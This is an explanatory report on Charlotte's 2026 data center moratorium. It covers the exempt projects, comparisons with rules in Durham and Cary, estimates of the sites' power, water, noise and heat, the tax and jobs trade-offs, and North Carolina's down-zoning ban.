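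If the city's power estimate covers all five buildings, Powerhouse would draw 120 to 200 watts per square foot, half the density the June list implies. At that density, American Tower's building would draw about 5 to 8 MW rather than 10 to 16. That is still more than the 3 MW that staff expected.

Digital Realty, a Dallas-based data center company, is developing Moore's Chapel and Digital Uptown. It paid $160 million for the 156-acre Moore's Chapel site before it had the rezoning it needed, according to Bisnow.

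It is less clear that state law required the city to exempt Digital Uptown. The project was allowed by right, so it had no rezoning to rely on. Staff described it as "in permitting", so it may or may not have had a building permit by June 8. State law would have protected the project if it had one. Otherwise, the exemption may have depended on a city policy that state law does not clearly require. Deputy City Manager Alyson Craig told the committee that the city would exempt any project whose developer had submitted "a full set of construction plans" before the moratorium began, Anderson reported.

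Digital Uptown may therefore be the only exempt project that the city could have paused without proving an imminent threat to health or safety. Pausing it would have raised the total power of the stopped projects from 3 MW to 15 MW, about 2% of the power of all projects on the list.

American Tower had filed a rezoning petition with a site plan, but a site plan is not a set of construction plans. The company couldn't get a building permit for the data center until the council approved the rezoning.

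### What have the exempt projects done since June?

Moore's Chapel had a major tenant before the pause. In April, Digital Realty told investors that it had signed its largest lease, for 200 MW in Charlotte, according to MarketBeat. The tenant, which the company did not name, will use the computers for AI inference, which means running trained models to answer users' requests. The lease covers half of the campus's expected power.

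The *PowerHouse* page of the trade directory Baxtel, which also covers nearby sites, lists the first Moore's Chapel building as started in 2026 and the second as planned. In August, WSOC-TV's *Multimillion-dollar power substation planned near Charlotte airport* (2026) reported that Digital Realty was paying for a substation to supply the campus. Officials said neighbors would not be charged for it. WSOC-TV also reported that Duke Energy would own and build "the data center", almost certainly meaning the substation.

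*PowerHouse Charlotte Project Team Currently Developing Huge Site* (PowerHouse Data Centers, 2025) reported that the Powerhouse campus was still in permitting in January 2025. The company planned "powered shells", buildings supplied with electricity where tenants install their own computers. By November 2026, the Baxtel directory listed the campus as under construction, with an opening planned for 2027 and expansions through 2031. Its schedule added 150 MW in the third quarter of 2026 and another 100 MW in each of the next two years. It's unclear whether the first 150 MW arrived on time. The exact stage of construction is also uncertain, because a directory listing is weaker evidence than a building inspection.

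The most visible change has been in Uptown, where Digital Realty is replacing the Court Arcade, a 1920s office building that William H. Peeps designed for lawyers working near the county courthouse. Digital Realty bought it and an adjacent parcel for $16 million, according to Charlotte Stories' *Historic Uptown Charlotte Building to Be Demolished for New $16M Data Center*. That price does not include the cost of building the data center. The new four-story building will expand the company's site on North Myers Street and will be more than five times the size of the existing facility, which Baxtel lists at 29,200 square feet.

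Digital Realty had planned to keep the Court Arcade's facade. But WSOC-TV's *Historic Uptown building facade could be torn down for data center* (2026) reported on August 13 that Mecklenburg County had approved a permit to demolish it. The permit cited "feasibility issues". Crews tore down the facade on August 31, almost three months into the moratorium, according to WSOC-TV's *Historic Uptown facade demolished for data center* (2026). If the project had needed a conditional rezoning, the council could have sought a condition to keep the facade.

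### Charlotte's exemption for a company's own computers

The three projects were already under way, but Charlotte's staff also proposed exempting new facilities that mainly serve their owner's internal operations. State law did not require this exemption. Sustain Charlotte, which supported the moratorium, argued for such an exemption so that the pause would cover sites where data processing is the main use of the land, without stopping hospitals, universities and manufacturers from running the servers they need for daily work.

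The exemption is sensible for a hospital server room, but the wording staff proposed has no limit on size or power. A bank that built a 20 MW data center for its own records would appear to qualify, even though the building would draw more power than Digital Uptown and American Tower's project combined.

Internal use is especially hard to distinguish from selling to others for telecommunications providers, which staff included among the eligible users. American Tower's customers on Hood Road would include wireless carriers. A carrier that put up a similar building to run its own network could argue that the exemption applied, but American Tower could not easily do so because it would be selling the service to others.

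The City of Charlotte says in its FAQ that it is not accepting applications for new data centers, but it does not mention the exemption there. A business planning its own server room would need to check the ordinance.

### How would other places treat the Hood Road building?

A 40,000-square-foot data center that serves outside customers could be paused in one place and allowed in another. The table shows how four local rules would apply to American Tower's plan, without considering whether the land has the right zoning.

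| Place | What a new data center needs to avoid the pause | Result for American Tower's building |
|---|---|---|
| Charlotte | Mainly serve its owner's internal operations, under the exemption staff proposed | Paused |
| Durham (city) | Be "incidental and subordinate" to another permitted use | Almost certainly paused |
| Durham County | Have no more than 100,000 sq. ft., closed-loop cooling, no diesel backup and a certified electricity estimate | Small enough, but the other conditions are unresolved |
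| Cary | Draw less than 1 MW | Paused at 3 MW |

American Tower's building would be 60,000 square feet under Durham County's size limit. But its site plan requires closed-loop cooling only for "primary" operations, so a county official would need to know what other cooling the building might use, including any outdoor evaporative cooling.

The plan also does not commit the company to a type of backup power. If the company used diesel generators, the building would fail the county's test despite its size. With batteries or another fuel, it might pass. American Tower would also have to certify how much electricity the building would use.

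Durham County's rules would treat American Tower's building the same way if a bank built it for its own use. Under Charlotte's proposed exemption, the bank's building would be allowed and American Tower's would be paused, even if the two had identical cooling and generators. Durham County's approach more closely matches the concerns about water and air pollution, while Charlotte's better protects businesses that need computers but don't sell computing.

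### Did the pause miss the large projects?

Judging by the June list, the moratorium did very little. The city paused an edge data center that the council could have refused anyway. Both hyperscale campuses continued, although hyperscale data centers were what residents had objected to.

City officials had said from the start that approved projects would continue, and they had little choice under state law. Supporters mainly wanted to stop developers from filing more applications under the old rules. Council member Dimple Ajmera said the pause could "prevent years of unintended consequences", Axios reported. Sustain Charlotte said the exemptions made a moratorium "even more urgent".

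The moratorium is better explained by the prospect of projects much larger than American Tower's building. A single new 300 MW campus would draw 100 times as much power, and in some districts a developer could build one without a council vote. It is harder to establish whether the pause has delayed a project that large.

There were signs of interest beyond the four projects. In March, Hoodline's *Data Center Gold Rush Poised To Remake Charlotte’s University City* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of local reporting and city records, described two possible developments that were not on the June list:

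- H5 Data Centers had asked the city to confirm that the zoning on two parcels in the University City area allowed data centers.
- Tribute Companies had asked the city to rezone about 78.5 acres near Galloway Road for up to 1.3 million square feet of data center or residential uses.

H5's request is the better evidence for the moratorium's value. If the zoning allowed a data center by right, the company would not have needed the council's approval to build one. The pause would have blocked H5 unless it filed full plans before June 8, because a request for a zoning letter is not a construction application. H5 could argue that the letter gave it a vested right, as Eco TIP West did in Chatham County, but there is no sign that it has.

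The Galloway Road proposal had more floor area than the city reported for Powerhouse, but it needed a rezoning, so the council could already refuse it. Tribute might have built homes there instead. It isn't clear what has happened to either proposal since March.

The Baxtel directory lists a 5C Group data center in Charlotte that could eventually reach 1,600 MW, roughly twice the combined power of the four projects on the June list. The listing doesn't show whether 5C has applied for permission or whether the site is inside the city limits, so there isn't enough information to count the project as one that the moratorium stopped.

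### Did developers rush to apply?

Developers had a reason to file before the vote, and Craig's public statement on June 1 left them a week to do it. A week is too short to design a large data center, but a company with nearly finished plans could have filed in time.

No rush of applications has been reported. This is only weak evidence that there wasn't one, because staff made the project list a week before the deadline, and a by-right application would not have come before the council. Permit records from May 11 to June 8 would be the best place to look for late filings.

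Charlotte's description of the exemptions also changed. In June, the city said that approved projects and those with "full and complete applications" could continue. By late October, the same passage mentioned only approved projects. This was probably a simplification, since the city still said that any project exempt under state law could proceed. But a developer who had filed by June 8 and was still waiting for approval could reasonably ask which description applied.

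No developer is known to have withdrawn a Charlotte project because of the moratorium. Developers withdrew proposals in nearby Matthews and Mooresville, but Baxtel attributes the Mooresville withdrawal to local opposition.

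## How much water, power and noise are at stake?

In September 2026, Charlotte's staff sought a longer moratorium, according to WSOC-TV's *Charlotte City Council eyes data center moratorium extension* (2026). They said this was partly because they needed more time to study research on data center impacts from the nonprofit World Resources Institute.

On August 3, staff gave a council committee a summary of impacts, the City of Charlotte's *Data Centers Update* (2026). It covers water, electricity, noise, air quality and heat, but has no measurements from Charlotte's data centers. The projects' planned power, data centers elsewhere in North Carolina and national averages give a better idea of the scale, though nearly every estimate depends on a data center's size.

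### How much power would the projects use?

A data center's heat, and often its water use, depend on how much power it uses. One megawatt can supply an estimated 650 homes, according to slides from the University of Kansas, assuming that a home draws about 1.5 kilowatts on average, or 37 kilowatt-hours a day. Other figures in the Charlotte and Durham debates work out to 750 or 800 homes per megawatt, so the home counts below could be up to a quarter higher.

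| Project | Expected power | Watts per square foot | Homes using as much electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Tower | 3 MW | 75 | About 2,000 |
| Digital Uptown | 12 MW | 73 | About 8,000 |
| Digital Moore's Chapel | 400 MW | 171 | About 260,000 |
| AREP Powerhouse | 300–500 MW | 240–400 | About 195,000–325,000 |

The two hyperscale campuses together could use as much electricity as all the homes in Charlotte if they ran at full capacity around the clock, which they may not do for years, if ever. The comparison is better for total energy than for peak demand, because homes use much more power than average on very hot afternoons or cold mornings, while a data center's computers run fairly steadily.

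The densities in the third column are far below the 1,000 to 5,000 watts per square foot implied by INDY Week's figure of 100 MW for an average data center. American Tower's building would need more than 30 times its planned power to reach 100 MW. That figure is a poor estimate for an ordinary data center of 100,000 square feet, although one filled with tightly packed AI servers might someday come close, because they can use far more power per square foot than older equipment. Campaigners who used the figure for small projects greatly overstated their power demand.

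Their concern about overall growth has better support. Data centers used about 4% of US electricity in 2024 and could use 9.1% by 2030, according to EPRI (2025), the electric industry's research institute. Axios' *What even is a data center?* (2026) cited a Department of Energy estimate of up to 12% by 2028.

Most of the concern about power in Charlotte involves large campuses. Small data centers could still use a lot of power together if a city approved dozens of them, or they could strain a local power line already near its limit.

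### Would data centers raise household bills?

State regulators approve the rates that Duke Energy's household customers pay. When the company builds power plants and lines, it asks the regulators to let it recover the cost plus a profit on its investment. The regulators then decide how much of the total households, businesses and industry should each pay.

A new data center can raise or lower household bills. If Duke builds a power plant mainly to serve it and the data center pays less than the added cost, other customers cover the rest. If the data center pays more than the cost of serving it, the extra money helps pay for the existing grid, and other customers' share falls. Duke says growth lowers its costs over time by spreading them over more customers, Axios Charlotte reported.

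That could happen, depending on the terms under which Duke sells the power. A utility has to plan power plants years in advance. If a data center opens late, uses less power than its developer predicted or closes early, Duke still has to pay for the plant. Households are safer if the contract requires the data center to pay for the capacity it reserved, even when that capacity goes unused.

The North Carolina Energy Policy Task Force has working groups on three possible protections. Large-load tariffs are special rates and terms for very big customers. "Bring your own capacity" rules would require those customers to supply or finance new generation. Load flexibility means data centers cut their demand when the grid is short of power, which could reduce the number of plants Duke needs. The task force also scheduled a presentation on the state consumer advocate's concerns about large customers,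 so the question remains open despite Duke's argument.

Who should pay for new power infrastructure was already an issue before the moratoriums. In October 2025, Duke Energy was planning new natural gas infrastructure for data centers and manufacturers, and a developer proposing a data center in Matthews, near Charlotte, tried to distance itself from the cost, according to WFAE's *Matthews data center proposal prompts concerns about power costs, consumption* (2025).

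Duke's critics and its executives also disagree about why demand is growing. At a state hearing in June, a lawyer for the watchdog group NC WARN said Duke had campaigned to attract businesses, including data centers. Kendall Bowman, who oversees Duke in North Carolina, replied that population growth was also driving demand, according to WFAE's *At state hearing, Duke Energy faces questions over its role* (2026). Population growth does contribute, but Charlotte would need to add about 260,000 homes to increase demand as much as Moore's Chapel would at full capacity, based on the homes conversion above.

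NCEJN (2026), a network that campaigns for environmental justice in North Carolina, claimed in a flyer that data centers account for about 80% of Duke Energy's "projected energy demand". It almost certainly meant 80% of the expected growth in demand, because Duke already supplies millions of homes and businesses.

Campaigners have also given different figures for Duke's proposed rate increase. A supporter of Durham's moratorium cited 15%, while meeting notes from NCEJN (2026) give 18%. Neither figure shows how much data centers would add to a bill. A rate request usually covers many costs, such as replacing old equipment and repairing storm damage, and the campaigners did not separate out data centers' share.

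Another often-quoted figure comes from a 2025 Bloomberg analysis, which found that wholesale electricity prices rose by as much as 267% over five years in some areas near data centers. Household bills did not rise by that much, because they also include the cost of local lines and other services. The figure is an especially poor guide to bills in Charlotte and Durham, where Duke generates most of its own power and households pay regulated rates instead of local market prices.

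Charlotte's staff told council members in August that the state budget for fiscal 2027 would end the sales tax exemption for electricity that data centers use. The added tax would raise public revenue, but it would not pay for Duke's power plants or directly reduce anyone's power bill.

Hyperscale data centers pose the main risk to household electricity bills because a single one can require new power plants and major transmission lines. A 3 MW building is too small to have much effect on rates across Duke's territory.

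### How do data centers use water for cooling?

Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. Air or liquid carries that heat away from the chips, and the cooling system then releases it outdoors. About 30% of a data center's power goes to cooling, according to the University of Kansas slides, though the share varies with climate and design.

Evaporative cooling works much like sweating. The system exposes warm water to outside air, some of the water evaporates, and the evaporation carries away heat. It uses relatively little electricity, but the operator has to keep replacing the water and occasionally drain some of what remains, because minerals build up in it.

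In a closed-loop system that doesn't also evaporate water outdoors, fans blow outside air over coils to cool the liquid inside. This works well in winter. Hot air removes less heat, so in summer the fans work harder and the system may need chillers, which work like large air conditioners. These systems therefore typically use more energy, especially in summer, as the National League of Cities' *Key Questions for Considering a Data Center in Your Community* (2026) explains.

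Closed-loop systems can keep a data center's water use below 100,000 gallons a day, according to the Metropolitan North Georgia Water Planning District's *Why Water Planning for Data Centers Matters*. That is a large saving for a hyperscale campus but would still be a lot of water for a small building, so a rule requiring closed-loop cooling would not cap water use.

The extra electricity could be substantial too. If Moore's Chapel used 30% of its 400 MW, or 120 MW, for cooling, a design that needed a quarter more cooling power would add 30 MW, as much as ten American Tower projects. Actual designs may need more or less, but the example shows why Charlotte's staff described the choice as a trade-off between energy and water.

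### How much water is a lot?

Staff told Charlotte's council that the data center near University Place would use 1.2 million gallons of water a day at its summer peak. WFAE reported that this is roughly what 4,000 homes use. That is about 1% of the homes in a city of more than 900,000 people, so the campus would be a very large customer but would not come close to using up Charlotte's water by itself.

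Axios identified the project as AREP's and reported that it "uses" 1.2 million gallons a day. But the project was still under construction, and the staff figure was the most it could use per day in summer. The figure is useful as a peak, but multiplying it by 365 would overstate annual use.

*Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a paper on data centers and public water systems, argues that a data center's highest daily use is a better measure of the strain on the system than its annual total, because a utility has to meet demand on the hottest days. Treatment plants, pumps and pipes all need enough capacity for those days, even if they have plenty to spare in January. The paper finds that large data centers with evaporative cooling often use more than a million gallons on a peak day, so the Charlotte estimate is believable.

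Water use by data centers elsewhere in North Carolina varies widely. Meta's 30 MW data center in Forest City, west of Charlotte, used 4.2 million gallons in 2024, according to WFAE's *Data centers use a lot of water* (2026). WSOC-TV reported that Google's data center in Lenoir used 327 million gallons that year, nearly 80 times as much. The table compares the projects for which power figures are also available.

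| Data center | Power | Water per day | Gallons per MW per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Forest City | 30 MW | About 11,500, average for 2024 | About 380 |
| Average US data center, scaled to 150 MW by EPRI | 150 MW | 340,000, average | About 2,300 |
| Proposed Apex project, withdrawn | 300 MW | Up to 1 million | Up to 3,300 |
| AREP Powerhouse, Charlotte | 300–500 MW | Up to 1.2 million in summer | Up to 2,400–4,000 |

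The last two rows give maximum use and the first two give averages, so the two pairs are not directly comparable. The Powerhouse row also assumes that the staff's water and power figures cover the same buildings. Even so, the table suggests that Powerhouse would use a lot of water because it would be huge, not because it would be unusually wasteful for its size.

Moore's Chapel would use about 150,000 gallons of water a day at Forest City's rate and about 910,000 at the national average. The difference equals the use of roughly 2,500 homes. The council approved a campus of this size in 2025, so the choice of cooling system is now one of the main factors that will determine its water use.

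Newer data centers may use more water than the one Meta opened in Forest City in 2012. Town manager Janet Mason said local officials "were shocked at how little water they used", according to WFAE (2026). Rob Cox, an energy expert at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, told WFAE that most data centers until now were built for jobs like "storing grandma's pictures", and that the shift to AI was just beginning. AI equipment uses more power in the same space, which makes it harder to cool with air alone.

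American Tower's building would use about 6,800 gallons of water a day at the national average rate for data centers, as much as 23 homes. The company claimed it would use closer to 100 gallons. EPRI reported that data centers use 0.1 to 9 liters per kilowatt-hour, and even the low end would be about 1,900 gallons a day at 3 MW. American Tower's claim is believable only if its cooling system evaporates almost no water. That is possible with a closed loop, but the site plan would not require one for all of the cooling.

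Small data centers rarely pose a serious threat to a city's water supply, though they could matter more if they relied on a well or a small local system. Concern about hyperscale campuses is reasonable, and the risk depends heavily on the cooling system and on water use during the hottest days of the year.

### The water behind the power

Power plants also use water. Most nuclear and gas plants in the Southeast make steam to turn a turbine, then evaporate water to cool the steam. Hager (2026) reported in *Experts say powering data centers uses more water than cooling them* that generating a data center's electricity takes much more water than cooling its servers.

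Catawba Nuclear Station, near Charlotte, uses about 30 million gallons of water a day to produce 2,300 MW, according to *Comments on the Charlotte Data Center Moratorium* (Drinkard, 2026), which sets out the Catawba Riverkeeper Foundation's position. At that rate, generating power for a campus like Moore's Chapel would use 5.2 million gallons a day from Lake Wylie, more than five times what the campus would use for cooling at the national average rate.

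Gas plants use less water. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an advocacy group, calculated that a typical efficient gas plant would use 155 million gallons a year to supply a 100 MW data center. For 400 MW, that would be about 1.7 million gallons a day. This is probably a better estimate for new data centers, because Duke is planning new gas plants partly to serve them, while Catawba Nuclear Station would keep running without them. Solar and wind power would use almost no water.

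Closed-loop cooling needs extra electricity, and generating that electricity uses water, but the net water saving is probably still large. In the Moore's Chapel example, the 30 MW of extra cooling power would use about 130,000 gallons a day at a gas plant, or 390,000 at the nuclear plant's rate. The campus could save most of the 910,000 gallons a day it would otherwise use at the national average.

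A gas plant would use roughly 13,000 gallons of water a day to power American Tower's project. That is nearly twice what the project would use for cooling at the national average rate, but it would still make little difference to a river.

### Drought and discharge

The Catawba River has enough water for homes, industry and wildlife in most years, according to Drinkard, but not in droughts like those of 2001, 2007 and 2026. During a drought, utilities and other large users along the river follow the Low Inflow Protocol, an agreed plan for using less water as supplies shrink. The foundation wants large data centers to have conservation plans that fit the protocol.

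This could be difficult for a data center with evaporative cooling. A homeowner can stop watering the lawn, but the computers still need cooling, which takes the most water in hot weather. An operator could switch to a cooling system that doesn't use water, reduce the computing load or use treated wastewater. Charlotte's data center task force discussed treated wastewater on August 19, Govly reported. Closed-loop systems reuse the same water every day, although the NCEJN flyer claimed that data centers need fresh drinking water and cannot recycle it.

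The 2026 regional water plan for the Catawba, which Drinkard called the most accurate forecast available, leaves out data center growth because planners had too little reliable information. State researchers have had a similar problem with a water model. Members of the Energy Policy Task Force questioned the Department of Commerce data behind it and suggested using power companies' forecasts, but the researchers replied that they could use only public information.

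North Carolina's public records law exempts data centers' water use, according to WSOC-TV, which makes figures for individual sites harder to get. Catawba Riverkeeper Brandon Jones told the station that planning is especially difficult when nobody knows how much water the region could be using. Damien Williams, an assistant professor of data science at UNC Charlotte, argued at the May hearing that the public cannot rely on companies and utilities to monitor themselves, WHQR (2026) reported. The wide gap between Forest City and Lenoir supports their concerns, because an estimate made without a figure for the particular site could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

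Data centers discharge the water that doesn't evaporate. WFAE reported that about a third of the water for the canceled Apex project would have evaporated, leaving up to 670,000 gallons a day to discharge. This water can be warmer than when it arrived, according to the University of Illinois' *Data Center Expansion in Virginia*. It may also contain minerals and treatment chemicals. Sending it through a sewer lowers the direct risk to creeks because it has time to cool and passes through a treatment plant, but the plant needs enough capacity.

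The evidence for fears about groundwater is much weaker. A data center that buys city water doesn't draw from its neighbors' wells. Leaks of diesel or coolant could still contaminate the ground at small sites as well as large ones. That risk depends more on tanks, pipes and spill protection than on floor space.

### How loud are they?

According to Charlotte's staff, the main sources of noise are cooling equipment, which runs continuously, and backup generators, which operators test from time to time. Staff also noted that noise varies with each data center's design and surroundings.

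The NCEJN flyer put the noise from cooling systems at 85 to 95 decibels, well above World Health Organization guidelines. It gave neither a source nor the distance from the equipment at which the noise was measured. Without the distance, the figure can't show what a neighbor would hear. A level of 90 decibels at a bedroom window would be intolerable, but outdoors, the sound from a small source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. A fan that measures 90 decibels from 10 feet away would measure about 54 at 640 feet, which is quieter than normal conversation.

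Larger sites have more equipment, but noise doesn't rise in proportion to size. A hundred identical fans are about 20 decibels louder than one, and in open air, moving ten times as far away lowers the sound by about the same amount. A hundred fans at 1,000 feet would therefore sound about as loud as one at 100 feet. Walls, hills and the direction the fans face can change the result considerably.

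Standard noise measurements give less weight to low frequencies because people hear them less well, so a steady low hum can bother residents, particularly at night, even when a data center meets its decibel limit. Charlotte's staff were studying this in August, and in September they were still deciding how much noise to allow, according to WFAE's *Charlotte could extend data center moratorium by nine months* (2026).

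Of the fears about data centers, noise applies most clearly to small ones. A 3 MW building beside houses could disturb people more than a hyperscale campus half a mile away. The Hood Road neighbors had good reason to ask for a noise limit at the property line, even though the data center there would be far smaller than the ones in the news.

### Generator exhaust and carbon emissions

Exhaust from diesel backup generators contains nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and fine particles that can get deep into the lungs. Charlotte's staff listed both pollutants as local and regional health risks.

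The amount of pollution that reaches neighbors depends on how many generators a data center has and how long they run. One or two large generators could back up a 3 MW data center. A 400 MW campus would need more than 130 generators of 3 MW each to back up its full load. In an ordinary year, most of them would run only for tests and short outages, but during a long blackout they could all run at once.

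xAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee, where the company used gas turbines to power its computers, has influenced views of data centers in North Carolina, WHQR reported. The site is a reason for caution about letting a company run fossil fuel generators as a regular power source, but residents can learn much less from it about a data center that uses a generator for a few hours a year.

The city's August findings include no measurements of exhaust near a Charlotte or Durham data center, and staff were still working on air pollution monitoring in September. Exhaust is a concern at both small and large sites, but at a small site the concern depends mostly on where the generator is and how often it runs.

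Data centers' carbon emissions come mainly from the power plants that supply them. According to a United Nations University report that NCEJN cited in its meeting notes, the world's data centers used 448 terawatt-hours of electricity in a year and caused 208 million tons of carbon dioxide emissions. At the same rate, Moore's Chapel would cause about 1.6 million tons a year at full capacity, compared with 12,000 for American Tower's project. Duke's nuclear plants would lower both figures, but by less if Duke built gas plants to meet the added demand.

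### Could a data center heat a neighborhood?

Climate scientist Jacob Scheff said some studies had found neighborhoods right downwind of a data center to be "maybe a degree or two hotter", according to UNC Charlotte's *Jacob (Jack) Scheff joins Queen City News*. Charlotte's staff also concluded that waste heat can measurably warm the surrounding area.

A hyperscale campus would release enough heat to make this plausible. Moore's Chapel would release up to 400 MW from a 156-acre site, about three times the energy that sunlight delivers to the same land, averaged over day and night. Wind would carry much of the heat away, so the effect should fade with distance. A degree or two would still matter on a hot night in a neighborhood with few trees, where older homes may not have air conditioning.

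American Tower's building would release about 3 MW of heat. Even spread over just the 12.4 acres where the company wanted commercial zoning, that would be less than a third of the average sunlight falling on the land. Someone standing beside the exhaust fans would notice the heat, but it would probably not warm the wider neighborhood.

The cooling system also affects where the heat goes. Evaporative cooling carries much of it away in water vapor, while dry cooling blows hot air into the surroundings. A city that requires data centers to use less water could therefore get slightly more local warming, as well as higher electricity use.

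### Are the tax revenue and jobs worth it?

The financial benefits are easier to document than many of the harms. Google's Lenoir data center is one of its county's top taxpayers, WSOC-TV reported. A data center can bring in ten times as much in taxes as a warehouse on the same parcel, according to NAIOP Charlotte's *Data Centers in the Charlotte Region* (2026). NAIOP represents commercial real estate developers, who would profit from building data centers, but a gap that large isn't surprising, because data centers are full of expensive computers that local governments can tax and a warehouse may hold mostly shelves and boxes.

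Those computers also lose value quickly, so a county's revenue will decline unless the company keeps replacing its equipment. Any tax incentives reduce the benefit further. To judge what a project is worth, a council should ask for revenue estimates over ten or twenty years, after incentives, and subtract any public spending on roads and utilities.

Jobs are a weaker argument. Google has dozens of local workers in Lenoir, and WFAE reported that Meta's data center in Forest City offered few jobs once construction ended. The project approved in Rockingham would have one permanent job for every $40 million invested. Construction can employ many more people, including electricians and other skilled workers, but most of those jobs end when the building opens. In a longer report, the industry group REBIC (2026) emphasized high-wage construction, long-term operations and "outsized tax-base benefits"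 when projects are planned openly and have the right infrastructure.

Because data centers employ few people, they can also add little traffic and put few new demands on schools. Forest City's town manager called Meta an excellent neighbor, and Meta employees volunteered after Hurricane Helene. For a small town that has lost factories, a quiet building that pays a large share of the taxes may be a good deal. Charlotte has many other businesses competing for its land and electricity, so it has less reason to accept a project mainly for the tax revenue.

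The benefits and harms also fall on different people. Property taxes go to the city and county where the data center stands, while any increase in Duke's rates would affect customers far outside them. People downstream share the effect on the river, and the closest neighbors hear most of the noise. A hyperscale campus can therefore bring a local government more money than it spends and still leave some nearby households worse off. A small data center like American Tower's would bring in much less tax money and almost no permanent jobs, so the case for it depends mainly on how useful it would be to local businesses and wireless customers.

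## What rules could replace the pauses?

When the moratoriums end, Charlotte and Durham will go back to their old rules unless their councils have adopted new ones. A 2024 state law limits the new rules by barring local governments from down-zoning land without the owners' written consent. Down-zoning means changing the zoning so that owners may use their land less intensively or for fewer purposes.

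The legislature put the ban in Senate Bill 382, a hurricane relief bill that became Session Law 2024-57. The governor vetoed the bill on November 26, 2024, and legislators overrode the veto on December 11, according to the North Carolina General Assembly's *Disaster Relief-3/Budget/Various Law Changes* (2024). The ban took effect that day and also covers down-zonings that local governments adopted in the previous 180 days.

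Under the earlier law, nobody could ask a council to down-zone a neighbor's land without the neighbor's consent, but the council could do it on its own initiative, as Lovelady (2024), in *Limits on "Down-Zoning"*, explains. Now the council needs consent too. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Procedure for adopting, amending, or repealing development regulations* defines down-zoning as a change that does any of the following:

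- lowers the density of development allowed on the land;
- reduces the uses allowed there;
- creates a nonconformity outside a residential district, meaning a building, lot or use that was legal when it began but doesn't meet the new rules.

Every affected owner has to consent. A zoning district can cover many properties, so one owner's refusal could block a change to the district's list of uses.

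### Why might Charlotte have less room than Durham?

Charlotte's code allows data centers by right in about eight districts. If the council limited hyperscale data centers to industrial districts, owners in a commercial district that now allows them would lose that use, so the council would probably need all of their signatures. Charlotte was unusual in having defined data centers before its moratorium, and that earlier definition now makes new limits harder to adopt.

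Durham's code did not mention data centers. If the city creates a category for them, allows them in industrial parks and sets standards, it can argue that it is adding a use instead of taking one away. Leland, a town near Wilmington, took this approach in the spring, although it had received no data center proposals. It added data centers to the uses allowed in its innovation district, which covers only the Leland Innovation Park, and required conditional zoning for each project, according to WilmingtonBiz (2026).

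Durham would have a harder time making this argument because its staff have already approved data centers as light industry or flex space. A landowner could say that those categories have always included data centers and that a narrower rule would remove them. Lovelady expects that rules for new uses, such as cryptocurrency mining, will often be down-zonings because they usually restrict something. A new height limit or setback (the required distance between a building and the property line) could also make some of Durham's existing data centers nonconforming.

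### How far does the ban reach?

Lawyers writing in the National Law Review argued that the down-zoning ban gives owners a vested right in their existing zoning, which local governments cannot change at will. Opponents of Charlotte's moratorium made a similar argument in May. Eco TIP West went further in its suit against Chatham County, asking the court to declare that the moratorium itself violated the down-zoning law. That claim is harder to accept, because a separate statute expressly allows moratoriums and a pause leaves the list of permitted uses unchanged. It's unclear whether the judge who ruled for the company addressed it.

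Lovelady finds the wording much less certain. The ban on "fewer uses" could refer to which uses a district allows or only to how many. If a town removed short-term rentals from a residential district but added three-unit and four-unit buildings, the list of allowed uses would be longer, and the town could argue that it had not down-zoned anything. By that logic, Charlotte could remove hyperscale data centers from a district and add two other uses, such as bakeries and dance studios. But down-zoning is usually understood in terms of what an owner can build, and a court might not accept that those additions make up for losing a 400 MW campus.

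At Charlotte's May hearing, the attorney Kasey Moraveck proposed requiring a special use permit for each hyperscale data center, which raises a similar problem. Owners could still apply to build one, but they could no longer build one by right. Lovelady considers it unclear whether such a change reduces the permitted uses. The answer matters in Charlotte because the proposal is one of the mildest ways to regulate by-right projects.

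Even setbacks and planted buffers could violate the ban, since they reduce how much of a lot an owner can build on. The risk of creating a nonconformity is lower on vacant land, where there is nothing to become nonconforming. Lovelady suggests a city could also apply new standards only to later development, but warns that a court might see this as the same thing under another name. The UNC School of Government's slides, *New Limits on Down-Zoning in North Carolina*, add that changes affecting only residential districts are unlikely to violate the ban on nonconformities.

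The ban appears to cover only zoning, though Lovelady notes some wording that suggests otherwise. A citywide noise ordinance does not set density or list permitted uses, so Charlotte could probably tighten its noise limits even for existing data centers. This may be the city's safest new rule, and it would address one of the better-supported complaints about small data centers.

Commentators also disagree about how much the down-zoning ban matters. Carolina Journal's *New NC law protects property rights by limiting local down-zoning* predicted that everyday zoning might change only marginally, as in Arizona, Florida and Oregon, which have had similar laws for decades. As an example of what the law would stop, it cited Nags Head, which responded to a workforce housing proposal by banning multifamily housing from the only district that had allowed it. A later Carolina Journal opinion piece,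 *NC's down-zoning ban*, argued that the law significantly restricts local planning, especially in smaller towns. The second view fits data centers better, because most zoning codes were written before anyone expected 300 MW campuses. In September 2026, the UNC School of Government's workshop *Data Centers and Zoning in North Carolina* still posed the question of how far local governments could go.

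### Who can regulate what?

No single body controls all the effects that residents raised at the hearings. The table shows the main division of powers.

| Body | What it can regulate | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| City councils and county boards | Definitions, locations, setbacks, screening, noise and conditions on rezonings | The down-zoning law |
| Water and sewer utilities | Connections, use of reclaimed water and discharge into sewers | Little control over sites that use wells or hardly any water |
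| North Carolina Utilities Commission | Duke Energy's rates and terms of service | Does not decide where data centers go |
| State Department of Environmental Quality | Air pollution from generators and discharge into rivers | Applies pollution standards, not local land-use plans |
| General Assembly | Taxes, statewide standards and the powers of the other bodies | Needs agreement between the House and Senate |

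A council has the most influence when a developer needs a rezoning, but it cannot attach conditions to a particular site through an ordinary rezoning. It has to use a type that allows them. UNC School of Government's *Conditions Not Allowed for Conventional Rezonings* describes a case in which Asheville tried to attach conditions to an ordinary rezoning of 62 acres for a shopping center. The court held that the rules must be uniform throughout a zoning district.

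Conditional zoning avoids that problem, but *N.C. Gen. Stat. § 160D-703* requires the developer to agree to each condition in writing. Charlotte therefore cannot force American Tower to accept a 3 MW cap or a noise limit at Hood Road, but it can refuse the rezoning unless the company agrees to them. Written agreement also satisfies the down-zoning law, and Lovelady expected local governments to turn to conditional zoning for that reason. Conditional zoning does not help with a by-right project like Digital Uptown.

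Charlotte and Durham can also influence by-right projects through water service. A city utility could require large customers to use treated wastewater where pipes for it are available, limit how much water they use on peak days, or set standards for what they send into the sewer. These are terms of service, not zoning rules, so the down-zoning law probably doesn't apply. The terms would be easier to defend legally if the city applied them to every large user, including factories.

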